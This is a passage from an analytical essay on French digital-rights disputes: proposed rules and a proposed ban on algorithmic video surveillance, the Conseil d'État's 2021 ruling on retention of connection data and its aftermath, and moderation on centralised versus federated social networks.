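Supporters of VSA in parliament have proposed fairly detailed limits. One amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, drawing on the Olympic law, rules out biometric identification, biometric data and face recognition. The software may not automatically link its results with other personal data. It may only signal the event it was programmed to detect, and no prosecution or decision about an individual may rest on that signal alone. The people in charge must keep control of the software throughout.

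Another proposal before the Assemblée nationale deals with who may switch the software on. The authorities could authorise it for at most five years, and only where it was proportionate to its purpose. They would have to publish their reasons, the area covered and how the public would be informed. The operator would keep a register of what happened after each alert and of who had seen it. The register may be the most useful of these ideas, because an inspector could use it to count how many alerts led to anything and notice if staff were acting on some kinds of alert far more than others.

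The shops bill, as adopted by the Assemblée nationale, also required shops to inform the public beforehand and made the processing subject to the GDPR. Together, such rules would correct most of what the Grenoble court found wrong in Moirans.

La Quadrature du Net does not think better rules can solve the problem. In its January 2023 note to parliament, it argued that VSA processes biometric data and that the government could not show this to be absolutely necessary for the Games. The Olympic law's ban on biometrics does not resolve this objection, because the two sides disagree about whether analysing bodies and behaviour is biometric. The association also called legalising VSA one use at a time a dead end, and concluded that parliament should prohibit the technology.

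The left-wing party La France insoumise drew on that conclusion in an amendment to the bill on the 2030 Games. The amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have replaced the Olympic trial with a ban on algorithmic processing of images from street cameras and drones "in all places". Its sponsors cited La Quadrature du Net's view that no safeguard could contain the technology.

A ban that broad is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to establish that the software is installed. Ease of enforcement matters because four and a half years passed between Le Querrec's first letter and a judgment against one small town. A rule that permits some functions and forbids others requires someone to check the settings in every town after each update.

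But the ban would also cover software that detects smoke on an empty platform or counts cars at a junction. Worries about profiling the poor or following people through the streets barely apply to either. The association would have to answer that equipment bought for a harmless use will later be used for something else. The extensions since 2023 make that a serious argument against relying on the government's promises. It is less convincing against a statute that allowed only fire detection, because parliament would have to amend it before anyone could lawfully go further.

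## His criticism of the Conseil d'État and of centralised platforms

The fear that the state will use a system for more than its original purpose is older than VSA and is also part of a long French dispute over connection data (who contacted whom, and when). Le Querrec spoke about that dispute on 6 May 2022, at a conference on whether the rule of law in France was coming to an end. A lawyers' union (the Syndicat des avocats de France), a judges' union and a journalists' union organised the conference. He used the retention of connection data as an example of the Conseil d'État's political role, in a talk that the lawyers' union published in June.

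Calling a court political can mean that its judges favour the government, or that they fill gaps in the law with their own view of what the state needs. The retention case offers some evidence of both, but rather more of the second.

The litigation, which challenged decrees from 2011, 2015 and 2016, was well under way when Le Querrec joined the association in 2019. By early 2022 he belonged to its *collège solidaire*, a group of members who represent it in place of a president. In that capacity he represented the association in a related case before the Conseil constitutionnel, according to the brief that La Quadrature du Net (2022) filed there. The brief doesn't name him as its author.

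### A year of everyone's records

French law generally required telecoms operators to erase or anonymise traffic data. An exception allowed the government to postpone this for up to a year to help criminal investigations, and a regulation turned that exception into a duty to retain every customer's data. According to the Conseil d'État's *French Data Network et autres* (2021), operators had to keep data identifying the user, the device and the recipient, as well as the date, time and length of each communication. For telephone calls, they also had to keep the location. An operator that failed to do so risked a €75,000 fine, and its staff risked a year in prison.

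A separate decree required companies that host online content to keep data about their users, including pseudonyms, email addresses and payment details. Such records reveal a lot even without the content of messages. For example, anyone who sees that a woman called a cancer clinic, then her sister, then a notary can guess that she has cancer.

La Quadrature du Net challenged the rules alongside French Data Network and other non-profit providers. The commercial operators Free and Free Mobile brought their own claims in 2018. The associations asked for a penalty of €50,000 for each day the government delayed and €31,415 in costs.

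In July 2018 the Conseil d'État put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. One was a leading question, which asked whether general retention should not be regarded as justified by the right to security and the needs of national security, given "serious and persistent threats".

### The EU court's limits

The EU court answered on 6 October 2020. It accepted some general retention, but tied what a state may demand to its reason for demanding it:

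- When a state faces a serious threat to national security, it may order operators to keep everyone's traffic and location data. An independent body must review the intelligence services' access beforehand.
- To fight serious crime, a state may order only targeted retention, limited to certain areas or groups of people. It may also order operators to freeze a particular person's data for a short time, which lawyers call expedited retention.
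- To fight lesser offences, a state may not require operators to keep such data at all.

The French prime minister asked the Conseil d'État to uphold the national rules anyway. He argued that the EU court had plainly exceeded its powers, because the treaties leave national security to the member states, and that its judgment left France unable to meet its constitutional duty to protect the public. La Quadrature du Net (2021) replied that this defence would in substance deprive the judgment of any effect. It added that the EU court had rejected general retention partly because the practice had very little use.

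### How the Conseil d'État reached its decision

On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État, sitting in its most senior judicial formation, rejected the prime minister's first argument. It held that a French administrative judge may not check whether the EU court has exceeded its powers, or treat a judgment as non-binding on that ground. The French government's request had a precedent, since Germany's constitutional court had claimed this power in May 2020 in a dispute over the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

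The judges took the second argument more seriously. They derived a test from the principle that the constitution remains at the top of the French legal order. When a claimant shows that a French rule conflicts with EU law, the government may reply that removing the rule would leave a constitutional requirement without effective protection. The judge then keeps the rule if EU law does not protect that requirement to an equivalent degree and removing the rule would indeed have the effect the government claims.

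The requirements in this case were to safeguard the nation's fundamental interests, prevent breaches of public order, fight terrorism and find offenders. The Conseil d'État held that EU law did not give these requirements equivalent protection, because these matters belong exclusively or mainly to the member states.

The judges nevertheless concluded that France could respect the EU limits and still meet its constitutional requirements. *Connection data*, the Conseil d'État's summary of the ruling, gives the reasons. The threat to national security was serious enough to justify keeping everyone's data. Keeping it all to prosecute crime was unlawful, except for less sensitive items such as names, IP addresses, and account and payment details. But targeted retention would not work, because nobody can say in advance who will commit a crime or where. Investigators could instead use freezing orders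 on the data that operators already held for national security.

This last step matters most in practice. Suppose two kidnappers speak by phone in March and the police identify one of them in September. The operator is not allowed to keep records for kidnapping investigations, but it has kept the March records because of the terrorist threat, so investigators can order it to freeze them and hand them over.

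The government lost on some points. The judges ordered it to reassess the threat regularly, under the courts' supervision, and limited the use of connection data to sufficiently serious offences. They also found the safeguards on intelligence work too weak, because the commission that reviews requests for data could only give advice. No prime minister had ever ignored its advice against access to such data, but the judges still wanted the law changed. They gave the government six months to amend the regulations.

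### Was the ruling political?

Within weeks of the decision, Simon (2021) reported in a commentary for the Club des juristes, a legal think tank, that people had hailed it as one of the court's most important in recent years. On 14 May, Messaud and Levain (2021), two of Le Querrec's colleagues at La Quadrature du Net, accused the Conseil d'État in *CJEU rulings v. French intelligence legislation* of having "deliberately misinterpreted" the EU court. Le Querrec himself may not have put it so strongly.

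The Conseil d'État's reasoning is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that it simply did what the government wanted. If that had been its aim, it could have accepted the challenge to the EU court's powers, and it had no need to find fault with the intelligence rules. The Conseil d'État also later ruled against Nice over algorithmic video surveillance.

They are a weaker answer to the accusation of misreading. The EU court had separated national security from crime because the more serious purpose could justify a greater intrusion. Much of that separation disappears if the police can search data kept for national security when they investigate serious crimes. On 5 April 2022, a month before Le Querrec's talk, the EU court rejected such an arrangement in an Irish murder case. It held that investigators of serious crime may not access data that operators keep generally for national security.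 The ruling strongly supports the association's legal argument, but it does not show that the French judges misread the earlier judgment on purpose, since the 2020 text left them more room for argument.

The Conseil d'État's best argument is the practical one that only the discovery of an offence can show which data were useful. Even *Le Conseil d'État, gardien de la sécurité*, an academic critique of the ruling, accepts this. It also gives the EU court's answer that general retention would then become the rule, and the state would keep vast amounts of data of no interest to security. The Conseil d'État's argument would justify storing almost anything, because any record might turn out to matter. It does establish that the police would lose some evidence under targeted retention. Whether the constitution forbids France to accept that loss is a matter of judgement, and here the word "political"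 seems fair.

The Conseil d'État both judges cases and advises the government. Nine days after the ruling, the government sent it, as adviser, an impact study for the amendments that would put the ruling into law. French rules bar individual members from judging a decree if they took part in the advice on it, but the institution still helped shape the new system and later heard challenges to it.

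People who care about civil liberties can also have doubts about the EU court. At the same conference as Le Querrec, the honorary judge Evelyne Sire-Marin praised the 2020 judgment as real progress and said France had refused to apply it. But in *État de droit, état de quel droit ?*, Sire-Marin (2022) questioned whether the EU court should be the supreme guardian of the rule of law in Europe. She cited a 2008 judgment against a Greek constitutional reform that would have barred people who control media companies from public contracts.

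### Retention law since the ruling

In May 2021 the chair of a committee hearing at the Assemblée nationale (2021) wrongly told deputies that the "long judicial saga" was over.

Parliament replaced the standing duty that summer. The prime minister may now order operators by decree to keep traffic and location data for one year if there is a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security. Even without such an order, operators must keep the technical data that identify the source of a connection for a year, and the police can use those data against serious crime. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1361 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) specifies the categories of data.

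On 25 February 2022, in a case where Le Querrec had represented the association, the Conseil constitutionnel found that the old rules on general retention intruded too far on privacy. Sire-Marin told the conference that this decision, with another from December 2021 on investigators' access to phone records, had swept aside the Conseil d'État's ruling. That was too optimistic, because the February decision concerned wording that parliament had already replaced, and operators went on storing the data under the new system.

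In July 2022, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, dismissed the appeal in *Pourvoi n° 21-83.710* (2022). The published summary nevertheless requires judges to give EU law full effect, if necessary by not applying conflicting national rules, and contains none of the Conseil d'État's reservations about the constitution.

The annual orders were meant to make general retention temporary. In 2023 the Conseil d'État rejected a challenge to one of them, and its reasoning makes the time limit look rather weak. As Avril (2023) explained in a note on the ruling, the prime minister may renew an order only if the legal conditions still hold, and may end it early if they don't. But a new order does not require a new threat, or one of a different kind or intensity. A persistent terrorist threat can therefore justify retention year after year. Even if the duty ought to last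 as long as the danger does, as supporters would argue, a customer whose data an operator has stored every year since 2021 would see little difference from the old rule.

Pressure to retain connection data remains strong. Senators Canayer, Bonnecarrère and Leconte led an inquiry into its use in criminal investigations and heard 56 people. They recommended that France make the subject a priority in Europe and take a "pragmatic approach" to retention, while tightening the procedure for access.

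EU law has also moved closer to the government's position on one point. In the HADOPI judgment of April 2024, the EU court allowed states to require general retention of IP addresses to fight crime of any kind, provided that operators store them separately enough that no one can piece together a person's private life. By September 2025 the EU was consulting on possible new retention rules for criminal proceedings. The CCBE (2025), which represents the bars of 46 countries, responded to the consultation. New legislation could give the police a clearer right to the data than the French judges did.

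### Moderation on centralised networks

Le Querrec's April 2023 article in Après-demain concerns the power of companies. In the title, which translates as "Online content moderation: the failure of centralised social networks", he blames the way the networks are organised. On a centralised network, one company decides what everybody may post. A user who finds the rules too strict or too lax can leave, but loses touch with the people who stay.

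One common remedy is interoperability, which lets people on different networks communicate. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, deputies argued that it would let users leave a network whose moderation they disliked while keeping their contacts, and would give smaller and more ethical services a chance to compete. The amendment is the deputies' work and does not summarise his proposal. Mastodon already works in a similar way, as a federated network of many independently run servers that exchange messages and set their own rules.

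The main difficulty is that dividing power among servers also divides the work of moderation. A large company can pay moderators around the clock, while a small server may depend on two volunteers who are asleep when the abuse starts. If they ban a harasser, he can write to the same victim from an account on a more tolerant server. The volunteers can block that whole server, but this also cuts off its blameless users. Ermoshina and Musiani (2023) see promise in federation as a way for communities to deal with harassment, hate speech and disinformation, but also warn of pitfalls. Users are better off if they can choose their moderators, as long as some server has enough people willing to do the job.
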